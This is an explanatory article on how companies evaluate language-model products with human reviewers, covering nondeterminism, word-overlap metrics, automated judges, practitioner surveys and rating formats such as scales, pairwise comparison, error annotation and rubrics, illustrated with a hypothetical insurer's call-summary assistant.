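# Human evaluation of language model products in industry, and its bearing on trust in deployed systems

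## What does it mean to evaluate a language model product with human reviewers?

A large language model is a program that generates text after training on a very large amount of writing. Companies build products on these models, such as customer-service chatbots, tools that draft medical notes, and assistants that search a firm's documents. In human evaluation, people read a planned sample of a product's outputs and judge each one to help the company learn how good the system is. The company uses the results in its release decision, the choice of whether to make a new or changed system available to users. Software can score outputs too, but van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 practitioners and found that product teams still rely heavily on people.

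In a hypothetical example, an insurer records the phone calls in which customers report a claim. Software transcribes each call, a language model writes a short summary of the transcript, and a claims handler reads the summary instead of listening to the call. Before the insurer releases this assistant, two reviewers each compare the same 200 summaries with the calls and mark every summary acceptable or unacceptable.

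### Why the outputs are hard to test

Testers of ordinary software write down an input and the output that should follow, and the program passes if its output matches. Language model applications break nearly every assumption behind that routine, according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026). For example, the same input can give different outputs. A model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, which in theory removes the randomness, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains.

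In practice, some variation remains even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes 1,000 runs of a single request about the physicist Richard Feynman, all at that setting. The runs produced 80 different answers. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers differed because the server processes many users' requests in batches, and batch size changes with traffic. Batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. Once the engineers removed that dependence, all 1,000 answers matched. Strictly speaking, the model is a deterministic function, and *Dating the Model* (2026) suggests "practical non-determinism" as a better name for what users see. The distinction doesn't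 help a company that rents its model from a provider and has no control over the server. The provider may also update the model without notice. Each summary that the insurer's reviewers read is one of several that the assistant might have produced for that call.

Variation is harder to handle because no call has a single correct summary. Two competent claims handlers would choose different words and probably different details. *References Matter* (2025) measured this kind of difference in three collections of documents, each with several human-written summaries. On a scale of shared wording from 0 to 100, the human summaries averaged only about 25 to 29 when scored against one another. Many products also have no reference answer, meaning an agreed correct output to compare with. The insurer has thousands of calls but no reference summaries, and writing some would take the labour that the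 assistant is meant to save.

People have to read the outputs closely, because a small mistake can be serious. A developer of a healthcare speech system told van der Maden and colleagues that "one word wrong can negate the rest of the entire clinical report".

### The model and the product

Much published testing examines models on their own, using benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method) and leaderboards that rank models by their results. But people use models as part of a product. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI), describes the model as the engine and the system as the complete product around it. That product may include retrieval (a search step that supplies the model with relevant documents), filters on inputs and outputs, and connections to other software. Failures also take a different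 form in a product. A model's tendency to make things up might produce a false historical claim in general use and a non-existent refund policy in a customer-service chatbot.

The insurer's assistant could fail in ways that have little to do with the model and that the model's leaderboard position wouldn't show. The transcription software might get a date wrong. The company's standing instructions to the model, called the prompt, might specify three sentences when it takes six to cover the call. Or the handler's screen might cut off the last line.

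A company cannot test the model and the surrounding software separately and add up the results. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports a test in which the same surrounding software raised one model's score to the top of the scale on one dimension and left another model's score unchanged. This single counterexample doesn't establish how often such differences occur, but it shows that evidence about a product has to come from testing the product itself, in the configuration that users will use.

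### Before release and after it

Evaluation before release mostly happens under controlled conditions. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes this evaluation from monitoring, meaning any kind of measurement once a system is at least partly in operation. The report calls for both, since no controlled test covers everything real users do.

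The insurer's 200 summaries come from calls it already holds. If a storm the following month brings in hundreds of frightened people on bad phone lines, the sample may have contained almost nothing like their calls. Monitoring would pick up that change, as well as any change in the rented model. People can review summaries with the same instructions before and after release. A bad result before release can stop the release, but by the time monitoring produces one, handlers have already acted on faulty summaries.

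### Measuring a system and approving an output

People also check outputs as part of their daily work, which is easy to mistake for evaluation. For example, a claims handler may have to click "approve" before a summary enters the claim file. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a required approval of this kind a gate, because no output takes effect without it. They contrast it with periodic review, such as a weekly audit of logs, which comes too late for the decision in question and can change only how the system behaves later. A delayed review can still be a gate. If the insurer held back a whole week's summaries until someone had reviewed them, the reviewer could still stop any one of them.

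Baum and Laux's scheme covers systems in operation and leaves out evaluation before release, but that evaluation follows the same logic as the weekly audit. The two reviewers' marks do not affect any of the 200 claims, but are used to estimate how the assistant performs on calls of that sort.

The difference matters because approval records look much like evaluation data. If handlers approve 98 of every 100 summaries, the assistant may be excellent, or the handlers may be too busy to check properly. Requiring approval for every decision is the strongest and slowest form of control, and it "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput" (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026), so a rising approval rate could mean that people have stopped reading. Some companies leave the checking to their customers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that chatbot providers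 tell users to check the answers, and that AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, ask users to approve steps along the way. These checks may well catch individual mistakes, but they give the company no error rate unless somebody records what the checkers found and examines a sample of what they let through.

### Construct, measurement, metric and criterion

The question "Are the summaries good?" is too vague to answer by reading 200 of them. Van der Maden and colleagues separate four decisions that people tend to conflate when they discuss evaluation. The construct is the quality the team wants to assess, which for the insurer could be accuracy. A measurement is a way of observing that quality. Here, an expert in claims compares each summary with the call and counts the errors. A metric turns those observations into a number, such as errors per summary. The criterion is the standard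 that counts as good enough, for instance fewer than one serious error per 100 summaries. In the insurer's sample of 200, that criterion allows at most one serious error, since two would make exactly one per 100.

People can reasonably disagree at each of these steps. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators of AI systems, like social scientists studying democracy or ideology, can't observe the concepts they study directly and have to infer them from things they can observe. They advise writing an explicit definition before building the instruments, such as instructions for reviewers and rules for scoring.

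If the insurer defines accuracy before choosing how to measure it, claims managers and lawyers can decide whether a summary that leaves out the caller's injury is inaccurate or just incomplete, without knowing anything about software. Whether an expert reliably notices the omission after a forty-minute call is a separate question about the measurement instrument. If the insurer never writes the definition down, it will still get a number, but one reviewer may have counted omissions as errors and the other may not have.

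Choosing a criterion also means deciding how much harm is tolerable. One serious error in 100 may be acceptable if handlers phone the customer back before paying, but much too high if payment is automatic. The Singapore AISI guide offers two ways to set a threshold when no general standard exists. A team can list the failures it will not accept, however rare, then fix the system and retest it until those failures no longer appear in the tests. Or it can compare the system with something familiar, such as its previous version or people who do the same job. The second approach suits the insurer, because handlers who write their own call notes also make mistakes.

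Reviewers combine all of this into one judgement by marking each summary acceptable or unacceptable. The metric is the share of summaries they accept. It is quick to collect and easy to explain to a manager, but an engineer can't learn from it what was wrong with the rejected summaries.

### Counting shared words

Reading text to evaluate it is slow, and researchers have long looked for alternatives. *NLG Evaluation* (Reiter, 2026) traces these attempts in natural language generation, the study of how computers produce text. By 2010, two automatic metrics had in effect become standards in the wider field of language processing. Translation papers were expected to report BLEU and summarisation papers ROUGE, and human evaluation had become unusual at the leading conferences.

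BLEU and ROUGE compare an output with one or more human-written reference texts and count the words and word sequences they have in common. BLEU measures the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin presented in *ROUGE* (2004), was designed around recall, the share of the reference's sequences that also occur in the output. Later users often combine the two shares in one score.

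Suppose the insurer did have a ten-word reference summary, "A burst pipe flooded the customer's kitchen on Monday night". A summary that changed only "Monday" to "Sunday" would match nine of the ten words and score 0.9 on the simplest version of ROUGE. The summary "Late on Monday a pipe broke and water filled the policyholder's kitchen" is correct, but it shares only six words with the reference and would score 0.6. If the policy began on Monday morning, the higher-scoring summary could lead the insurer to deny the claim, because it dates the flood before the policy began. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) describes the same problem with a different example, in which a correct paraphrase loses points for using synonyms.

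Researchers knew about these weaknesses for years. In *NLG Evaluation 2025 vs 2015*, Reiter recalls a senior colleague who agreed that the scores meant little but used them anyway because they made it easier to publish papers and win grants. Work reviewed in *References Matter* suggests that metrics can follow human judgement reasonably well when outputs are poor, then diverge from it as outputs improve. Large language models made this divergence hard to ignore. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) recounts that people substantially preferred the summaries of GPT-3, an early large model, to those of older systems, yet ROUGE scored the GPT-3 summaries lower.

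Reiter argues that if a generated text may be better than the human one, its distance from the human one is no longer a fault. There is some evidence that short summaries have reached this point. For *References Matter*, three master's students rated human and machine summaries of 48 documents without knowing which were which. Summaries from the model Claude 3.5 averaged 4.75 out of 5 for coherence, against 4.54 for the human ones, and both averaged 4.48 for consistency with the source. With only three raters and such small gaps, the study does not establish that the machine writes better, but its results make the human summary an odd choice of gold standard. Even so, ROUGE, which measures overlap with human reference summaries, still appeared in 79% of the recent summarisation papers that the same researchers surveyed.

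Counting shared words can still be useful if the output is compared with its source instead of a reference summary. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) compared short machine-written highlights of hotels with each hotel's own description. Plain word overlap had a correlation of 0.63 (1 would be perfect) with people's judgements of whether a highlight contained errors, and it beat most of the more elaborate methods in the study. The insurer could likewise use its call transcripts as the comparison text, but word overlap can easily miss a negation, since "the customer had locked the door" and "the customer had not locked the door" differ by one word.

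The newer alternative is to prompt a language model to assess another model's outputs, a method often called LLM-as-a-judge. The judge needs no reference text and can apply a criterion such as accuracy to thousands of summaries. How well it works depends on the task, so a team has to check it against human judgement before relying on it.

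## How do companies evaluate these products in practice?

Automated judges are already common in industry, but companies mostly use them alongside people. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams behind working AI agents and 306 survey responses, collected between April and November 2025. Its main survey results come from the 86 respondents whose systems were in production or in a pilot. Of those who described how they evaluate, 74% rely on human checking, 52% use an automated judge and 42% use fixed rules. The 39% who use both people and a judge make up about three-quarters of those who use a judge.

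Every question was optional, and only 31 people answered that one, so the 74% represents 23 people. With a random sample of that size, the true share among everyone who runs such agents could lie anywhere between about 57% and 86%. The uncertainty is greater here because Pan and colleagues found respondents through their own professional networks and through events and a course for people who build agents. They advise against reading the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

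The category of human checking is also broad, covering both experts who help developers build test sets and staff who approve an agent's work as it happens. At one company, for example, an agent recommends an action and an engineer decides whether to carry it out. This approval is a gate in Baum and Laux's terms, and on its own it doesn't measure quality. The share of teams that measure quality through human review is therefore probably lower than 74%.

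Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark set. They relied on users' feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare results from users given different versions of a product. Of the other five, one built its set by having experts label examples from scratch, and four adapted material they already had, such as logs and support tickets.

The interviews suggest why so few teams had a test set. Regulated fields have little public data, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. Another team adapted its product so heavily for each client that no single test set would have suited them all. Feedback can also be slow. A team whose agent helps clinicians obtain insurance approvals learned about errors only later, from financial losses or delays for patients. Teams that build coding agents get feedback faster because they can compile the code and run tests on it straight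 away.

### Sending doubtful outputs to experts

Every interviewed team that used a judge combined it with human review. The judge gives each response a confidence score. Low-scoring responses go to an expert, and people also check a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Pan and colleagues cite two teams that work this way, one automating insurance work and the other supporting cloud engineers.

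Suppose the insurer's judge checks 1,000 summaries and gives 100 of them low confidence scores. Claims handlers read those 100, plus 90 drawn at random from the other 900. If three of the 90 are wrong, then roughly 30 of the 900 probably are, although with so few errors in the sample the real number could easily be 10 or 70. The handlers would have missed these errors if they had read only the low-confidence summaries, because the judge can give a high confidence score and still be wrong. Pan and colleagues report what teams told them and did not audit the systems, so their study shows that companies use this arrangement but not how many errors it catches.

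Younger companies often have much less evaluation in place. *AlphaEval* (2026) includes a survey of 27 companies connected to a startup accelerator, carried out in December 2025 and January 2026. Nine relied entirely on inspecting a small set of chosen examples by hand. Only three had structured test data with an automated pipeline. At 19 companies, developers did the testing as a side task. Five had dedicated testers, and three waited for users' feedback after release.

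### Ten practices

Surveys like these count methods but contain little about what people actually do. The best source on that is the interview study by van der Maden and colleagues, who spoke to 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. The participants worked on products ranging from legal research to voice control in cars, and their employers ranged from fewer than five staff to more than 500. Most built on existing models accessed through a provider. The researchers sorted what they heard into ten practices.

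| Practice | Practitioners who described it (of 19) |
|---|---|
| Informal "vibe checks" | 12 |
| Collecting feedback from users | 17 |
| Working with domain experts | 15 |
| Running automated tests | 13 |
| Turning vague qualities into criteria | 14 |
| Choosing metrics that colleagues can use | 14 |
| Making one-off checks reusable | 11 |
| Agreeing on what to evaluate | 13 |
| Documenting and sharing methods | 6 |
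| Arguing for time and money to evaluate | 10 |

In a vibe check, someone tries the product without a fixed procedure and forms an impression. Only three participants could explain with any clarity what they did. Vibe checks vary widely in effort. The designer of a creative writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different fictional characters, asked herself whether each line sounded like a real person speaking, and recorded scores out of ten in a large spreadsheet. A data scientist who built tools for law enforcement used his first impressions to decide what to look for, then generated a larger batch of outputs with different prompts and settings and gave them to users to rate.

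Collecting user feedback was the most common practice, usually through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but several participants doubted that they learned much from the buttons. A legal research tool can go wrong in very specific ways, and a thumbs-down doesn't identify which one occurred. Some teams therefore added a menu of likely complaints. Others watched people think aloud while using the product, which could show that developers and users wanted different things. In one such session, a user of a voice system for cars was delighted with a result that the engineers considered a bug.

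Teams brought in domain experts repeatedly during development. Lawyers checked legal accuracy, and interior designers used a platform an intern had built to score the outputs of a retail product. The experts often also helped decide what counted as good.

Participants had a low opinion of automated tests. Some consulted public leaderboards when choosing a model, but nobody ran a full benchmark suite to evaluate a finished product, and one called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for his purposes. Only three used automated judges, a much smaller share than in Pan and colleagues' survey. Both samples are small and the researchers recruited them differently, so the difference is weak evidence of whether the use of automated judges is growing.

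Much of the work was deciding what to measure. A researcher on an educational product kept a list of what he liked and disliked in its outputs and gradually turned it into written criteria. A data scientist in content moderation chose the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that deserved flagging with the share of offending items that the system caught. She chose it because colleagues could follow one number even if they didn't know how to calculate it.

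The remaining practices are organisational. At a company that makes case-management software, one participant held a meeting to establish what everyone meant by evaluation, and found that designers and product managers were thinking of the user's experience while the AI engineers meant something else. They settled on groundedness, the extent to which the customer's own documents support an answer. Product managers understood it better than the other options, and she said it was the one people "were rejecting the least". Other participants had to win support before they could evaluate at all. One explained that early in a project, user tests mattered only for helping the project compete for internal funding. That gives a team a reason to prefer tests that its product will pass.

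### The gap between results and action

The case-management company's team agreed on groundedness but still struggled to decide how to act on the score. The same participant asked what the team would do if it came out at 0.5, and the developers didn't want to answer. An engineer kept pressing for a plan, but the only one anyone offered was to watch for trends. Nobody replied when she asked whether the company would withdraw the product over bad scores.

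Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap, where a team has evaluation results but can't turn them into improvements. Seventeen of the 19 participants had experienced it. The case-management team had a construct and a metric but no criterion. If it had agreed on a minimum score beforehand, it would at least have known whether 0.5 should block a release.

Even with a criterion, the engineers still wouldn't have known what to repair. A groundedness score of 0.5 could mean that the search step fetched the wrong documents, or that it fetched the right ones and the model didn't use them. People's comments can be just as hard to act on. One team asked a young Black woman to try its chatbot, and she found it patronising. The team accepted her judgement but couldn't tell whether to change the instructions about tone, the chatbot's persona, the length of its replies or the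 course of the conversation.

The researchers advise the team to note, for each part of the product, how it is most likely to fail, how the team would notice and what it could adjust. The team should then change one thing at a time and record the effect. Suppose the insurer's reviewers reject 30 of the 200 summaries. The insurer could correct the transcripts of those 30 calls by hand and run the assistant again. If 20 of the new summaries are acceptable, the transcription software appears to be the main cause. But the assistant's output varies, so some of the 30 might have been acceptable on a second attempt even without the corrections. The insurer should therefore also rerun the assistant on the uncorrected transcripts and compare the results.

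Changing one thing at a time works less well when a fault comes from several parts acting together. One participant said he had needed a separate set of tests to find such a cause. The advice is based on what successful teams reported and on related work, and the researchers did not test it.

Sometimes better diagnosis would not help, because the decision to launch does not depend on the evaluation. The participant who spoke of needing separate tests also described teams that learned of a problem late in development, launched anyway and promised to deal with it later. They were then left with known faults that nobody would pay to fix.

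The figure of 17 out of 19 shows that the gap is familiar to people who evaluate products. It isn't an industry-wide estimate, because recruitment through professional networks probably favoured people interested in evaluation, and a company that never evaluates has no results to act on.

### Practice in 2022 and 2024

Practitioners relied on manual checking before the current generation of models. In 2022 Zhou and colleagues interviewed 18 people who worked on generated text and surveyed 61. According to van der Maden and colleagues' summary of the study, 71% trusted manual inspection more than automated metrics, yet 54% believed in using as many metrics as possible. Most of the sample was academic, and 77% evaluated mainly to report results in papers, so the study is better evidence about research habits than about how companies decide whether to release a product.

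Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people at Microsoft for *Beyond the Comfort Zone* and received 332 survey responses, 182 of them to the part about language models. They had emailed 12,878 people, so the response rate was under 3%. Of the respondents, 76.6% reported manual effort in testing, 46.5% said the choice of metrics tended to be ad hoc, and 36.3% reported that proper evaluation mechanisms were lacking or inconsistent. Van der Maden and colleagues misreport two of these figures, giving 76.6% as the share of effort that goes into manual testing and 36.3% as the share of teams that do have proper mechanisms.

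Of the Microsoft respondents, 50.6% had tried automated judges. Only 33.8% had tried setting up clear rubrics and scoring rules, so some were apparently using judges without a well-defined standard. Interviewees complained that the judges were "flaky" and gave inconsistent verdicts on similar responses. Teams still found them useful for a first pass before people checked the results.

Privacy rules generally stopped Microsoft's engineers from reading customers' conversations, which ruled out ordinary human review after release. Some teams had a judge read the conversations and return only an assessment. One team showed users the judge's rating and asked whether they agreed, so that it could compare the rating with users' opinions without reading the conversations. All the interviewed teams released new features to a small group first, often inside the company, and widened access in stages.

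### Two industrial projects

Real projects have to combine methods that surveys and interviews describe separately. *Exploring the Use of LLMs for Requirements Specification in an IT Consulting Company* (Pasquale, Piemontese and colleagues, 2025) describes a project at Fincons, a consultancy with about 2,000 employees. The company wanted to know whether language models could draft software requirements from presentations and meeting notes. Much of the output was user stories, one-sentence descriptions of a need in the form "As a..., I want to..., so that...". The researchers tested three models in the summer of 2024 and compared 13 to 20 stories from each with 19 that the company's analysts had written.

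They evaluated the stories in four ways. First, they matched the generated stories with the analysts' stories by hand. All three models missed some of the same needs, because these weren't in the source documents and only the analysts knew about them. Second, a program checked the form of each story, for example whether it combined several requests in one sentence. Third, two of the researchers scored every story from 1 to 3 on five qualities, including clear language and internal consistency, and then met to settle their differences. Finally, the analyst who had written the original documents reviewed a representative example of each type of document.

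The program and the human scorers disagreed about which source was best. The program found faults in 7% of the stories from the model Llama 3, the lowest share, and in 37% of the analysts' stories. But the human scorers judged 29% of Llama's stories unacceptable on at least one quality, the highest share, and 16% of the analysts' stories, the lowest. The numbers are small (Llama's 7% is one story out of 14), but they show how a team could pick the wrong tool by relying only on automated checks.

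The published average scores are also misleading. They put all three models ahead of the analysts, at 3.00, 2.95 and 2.86 against 2.71, but the model figures are identical to the models' scores for internal consistency alone, which looks like a copying error. Averaging each model's five published scores gives 2.69, 2.72 and 2.60, so two models were about level with the analysts and one was slightly behind.

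The human review had weaknesses that are probably common in company projects. The paper doesn't report how often the two scorers disagreed before they met. The analyst compared the models' drafts with her own work, which Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge could have biased her. They chose her because nobody else in the company knew the whole project. She thought the drafts lacked detail but would save 10% to 15% of the time spent on such documents. The company decided to try language models on more tasks.

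A more recent project at the engineering company Bosch compared practitioners' ratings with those of automated judges. The project, described in the master's thesis *Evaluating LLM-Based Log Analysis in Industrial CI Environments* (Hailu and Gupta, 2026), studied a tool that reads the long logs from failed software builds and explains what went wrong. Nine practitioners rated its explanations from 1 to 5 for correctness, completeness, clarity and actionability. They cared most about whether the tool had found the main cause and whether they could act on its suggestion.

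One judge, which ran on GPT-4o-mini, gave almost every explanation 4 out of 5 for correctness, while the practitioners' scores ranged from 1 to 5. Across 29 cases, the highest correlation between any judge's scores and the practitioners' was 0.31. Hailu and Gupta suggest that the judges rewarded explanations for covering many problems, including irrelevant ones. Both models they used as judges were small and are now old, so the result is weak evidence of what current judges can do. It does show that a judge and an engineer can apply the same named criterion differently.

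### Is informal checking a stopgap?

Researchers disagree about why practitioners still rely so much on informal checks. Zhou and colleagues described an "in-between phase" in which people used whatever metrics they could find. Nahar and colleagues call manual testing labour-intensive and inefficient, and list it among the problems that teams need to overcome. On this view, practitioners will rely less on informal checks as metrics and tools improve.

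Van der Maden and colleagues think that at least some human interpretation is necessary because of how language models behave. Companies put a general-purpose model to a specific use, its outputs vary, and reasonable users disagree about which are good. A falling score often doesn't show what to fix. The researchers cite the team behind Google's NotebookLM, which found that ordinary rating scales couldn't capture whether its AI-generated podcasts were entertaining.

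Companies might keep checking informally by hand because nothing else works or because they never pay for anything else. The figures of 71% in 2022, 76.6% in 2024 and 74% in 2025 don't establish a steady trend, since they measure trust in manual inspection, reports of manual effort and the use of human checking, each in a different population. Even a steady trend would be consistent with both explanations. Most of the startups in *AlphaEval* left testing to developers with other work to do, which suggests that money and time are part of the reason.

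The view that informal checks are a stopgap would gain support if teams adopted good metrics, gave up those checks and saw no rise in failures among their users. Coding comes closest to providing this evidence so far. Pan and colleagues found that compilers and test suites let teams improve their agents faster, which suggests that the need for human judgement depends partly on whether an automatic check exists. But code that passes its tests can still be hard to read or maintain.

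The best evidence for the opposing view would be informal checks that keep finding serious faults in products that have already passed a careful formal evaluation. A company could test this by planting known faults in a product. One group would explore the product freely, another would apply written criteria to a fixed sample, and the company would compare the results. None of these studies ran such a test. One interviewee called vibe checks "irreplaceable" and another described his team's approach as "not at all scientific", but we can't tell from either opinion how many faults the checks find.

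Some evidence suggests that people can write down part of what an informal check captures. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical, of whom 82% had tested models informally. Most (83%) wanted tools to make the process more structured or automatic. The researchers then built a system that rewrites standard coding tasks for a particular kind of user and judges the answers from that user's point of view. In one comparison of two models for a simulated beginner, one model's share of wins rose from 3% to 77% when the system tailored the tasks to beginners, but only to 6% when the tasks were reworded neutrally. However, the users were simulated, the judges were language models, and the study concerns people choosing between models rather than companies testing products.

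Pan and colleagues also expect human involvement to last, but for a different reason. Companies require a person to approve an agent's work at certain points to keep control of it. This supports requiring human approval, but it doesn't show that informal impressions measure quality well.

Informal checking is better at discovering new kinds of failure than at showing that failures are rare. A new product can fail in ways that nobody thought of when writing the evaluation criteria. If a manager at the insurer listens to five calls and notices that a summary leaves out the caller's injury, she has found something that the reviewers' instructions should cover. If she notices nothing wrong, she has learned very little, because even if one summary in 20 contained a serious error, a random five would all be free of them about 77% of the time.

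## What should reviewers be asked to do?

The insurer's two reviewers mark each summary acceptable or unacceptable. This is the simplest kind of judgement, and researchers use it often. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 research papers in which people judged long machine-written texts. They found yes-or-no judgements in 26% of the papers, pairwise comparisons in 22%, scales with a verbal label on each point in 22%, and purely numerical scales in 21%. The choice of format matters because every format leaves some of what a reviewer noticed unrecorded.

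Take again the burst pipe that flooded a customer's kitchen on Monday night. Suppose she also tells the insurer that she slipped and hurt her left wrist, and that a plumber stopped the leak on Tuesday afternoon. The assistant writes: "A pipe burst in the customer's kitchen on Sunday night. She slipped and hurt her left wrist. A plumber stopped the leak on Tuesday morning." The summary gets the time of the plumber's visit wrong, which hardly matters, but it also gets the day of the flood wrong, which matters a great deal because it puts the flood before the start of her policy.

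### Rating scales

With a rating scale, the reviewer compares the summary with the call and picks a number, typically from 1 to 5, for a quality such as accuracy. The team then averages the numbers across reviewers and summaries.

One reviewer might give the kitchen summary a 4 because nearly every detail is right, while the other gives it a 2 because one wrong detail could make the customer lose her claim. Both noticed the same error, but their average of 3 suggests the summary is mediocre, which neither of them thinks. Describing each point on the scale reduces the problem. If 2 means "contains an error that could change the decision on the claim", both reviewers should choose 2.

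An average score can hide rare but serious failures. If 190 of the 200 summaries earn a 5 and ten earn a 1, the average is 4.8, which looks excellent even though the assistant fails badly on one call in 20. The insurer would learn more from the share of summaries rated 1 or 2. Asking reviewers to mark each summary acceptable or unacceptable gives that kind of figure directly. But if a reviewer rejects both a summary with a clumsy sentence and one that would cause a wrongly denied claim, the two count the same.

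### Pairwise comparison and best-worst scaling

In a pairwise comparison, the reviewer sees the call and two summaries of it, and records which summary is better or that they tie. Reviewers don't have to decide what a rating of 4 means. When the comparison is between two systems, the score is a win rate. If a new version of the assistant wins 110 of 200 comparisons, loses 70 and ties 20, its win rate is 55% if only wins count, 60% if a tie counts as half a win, and 65% if the team reports wins and ties together. A win rate is hard to interpret unless the team explains how it treated ties.

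With more than two systems, teams commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each system a positive number, its strength *p*, and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

Software then finds the strengths that make the recorded wins and losses most probable. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so one system's strength can be fixed at 1. Suppose version A beats version B in 60 of 100 comparisons, and B beats version C in 60 of 100. If C's strength is 1, B's is 1.5 and A's is 2.25. The model then predicts that A would beat C in 2.25 / (2.25 + 1), or about 69%, of comparisons, even though nobody has compared them.

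The prediction depends on all three versions fitting on a single scale from worse to better. Reviewers might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity, and C to A for its brevity. No set of strength scores can reproduce that pattern, but the software will still print a ranking. A team can catch this by comparing the predicted win rates with the actual ones.

The insurer also can't learn from a ranking whether any version is good enough. The kitchen summary would beat a rival that gave the wrong day and also left out the injury, but the customer could still lose her claim. Pairwise comparison suits a choice between two versions. It can also support a release decision if one of the texts represents an accepted standard, such as the notes handlers write now.

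Best-worst scaling extends the comparison to several outputs at once, usually four, and the reviewer picks the best and the worst. With four outputs, those two choices settle five of the six pairs, since the best beats the other three and the two in the middle beat the worst. A system's score is the number of times reviewers chose it as best, minus the number of times they chose it as worst, divided by the number of times it appeared. A system that reviewers pick as best 30 times and worst 10 times in 100 appearances scores 0.2. A steady system that they never pick and an erratic one that they pick equally often as best and worst both score 0.

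### Marking the errors

In error span annotation, the reviewer highlights the exact words that are wrong and gives each error a type and a severity. The best-known scheme is MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), which comes from translation. Teams can choose their own weights, but a common version counts a minor error as 1, a major one as 5 and a critical one as 25:

Penalty per 100 words = 100 × (minor + 5 × major + 25 × critical) / number of words

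In the 25-word kitchen summary, the reviewer highlights "Sunday" as a wrong date and "morning" as a wrong time, which is a minor error. If she calls the wrong date major, the penalty is 100 × (1 + 5) / 25, or 24. If she calls it critical, the penalty is 104. She can't tell which is right from the recording alone, because the caller never mentions when the policy began. The insurer has to give her the claim file or a fixed rule, such as treating every wrong date of damage as critical.

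An engineer can use these records to find every summary with a wrong date and check whether the transcript already contained the mistake, which a rating of 2 would not let him do. Reiter, in *Can LLM-based eval replace human evaluation?*, argues that a team learns much more from annotation, especially by domain experts, than from crowd workers' ratings. He cites a study in which legal experts annotated machine-written legal texts and found numerous problems. He bases his view mainly on his group's experience with both methods and does not offer a controlled comparison.

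The weights are a value judgement. In this scheme, 25 trivial slips count as much as one error that could lead to a wrongly denied claim, so a team should report critical errors separately. Omissions need their own category because a reviewer can't highlight an injury that the text leaves out. If a tired reviewer overlooks half of the errors, the system will look twice as good as it is.

### Rubric checklists

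A rubric checklist breaks the judgement into specific statements, and the reviewer marks each as met or not met. For the kitchen call, a claims manager might write four: the summary gives the correct day of the damage (10 points), mentions the injury (7), reports that the leak has stopped (3), and blames someone the caller did not (minus 8). The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible, here 20. The example summary earns 7 + 3 = 10 points, or 50%.

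A summary that gave the right day but left out both the injury and the leak would also score 50%. The team can tell the two summaries apart if it keeps the individual marks. But those marks won't reveal any problem the manager didn't foresee. Getting the time of the plumber's visit wrong loses no points here, because none of the four statements covers it.

All five formats record somebody's opinion of a text. Reiter also describes a way to test what readers do with the text. In the Babytalk project, researchers showed doctors summaries of patient data, some written by a machine and some by people, asked what treatment decision they would make, and compared each decision with the correct one. The insurer could give handlers the kitchen summary and ask whether the policy covers the damage. This takes longer than marking summaries, but it measures the harm directly.

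### Six methods on the same texts

*Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, by Popp, Keck and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS, compares six ways of evaluating the same texts. To imitate a workplace assistant, the researchers gave four models a passage from the institute's intranet and a question about why the institute runs listening tests. Each model answered 20 times, and the researchers kept one good and one bad answer from each model. Twenty people judged these eight answers, with five people using each of four scoring methods. The other two methods were optional written comments and interviews afterwards.

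| Method | What each person did | Average time | Order of the models, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Scored each text from 1 to 5 | 26 minutes | GPT-4, Llama 2, Luminous, Mistral |
| Yes or no | Marked whether each text met each criterion | 33 minutes | GPT-4, Llama 2, Luminous, Mistral |
| Best-worst scaling | Picked the best and worst of four texts | 38 minutes | GPT-4, Mistral, Llama 2, Luminous |
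| Pairwise comparison | Compared every text with every other | 61 minutes | GPT-4, Luminous, Llama 2, Mistral |

GPT-4 came first with every method, while the order of the other three changed. Mistral is last throughout in the paper's text but second in its published best-worst scores. Popp and colleagues conclude that the choice of method can influence the result, but their data support this only weakly. On the rating scale the three lower models averaged 2.89, 2.81 and 2.72 out of 5, and another five people using the same scale might well have ranked them differently. The researchers acknowledge that groups of five are too small for a meaningful comparison of the models.

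GPT-4's lead is also partly due to how the researchers chose and averaged the texts. Luminous was the weakest model on the leaderboard they consulted, but its good answer beat GPT-4's good answer under all four methods. Its bad answer consisted of the letters A to E and pulled its average down. A company that could reliably filter out such failures might reasonably prefer Luminous, but it couldn't learn this from the averages.

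To check validity, the researchers compared people's scores with a computed measure of how close each text was in meaning to a reference answer. The scores from all four methods matched this measure fairly well. But the researchers had also used the measure to select the bad answers, so some of the agreement came from that selection.

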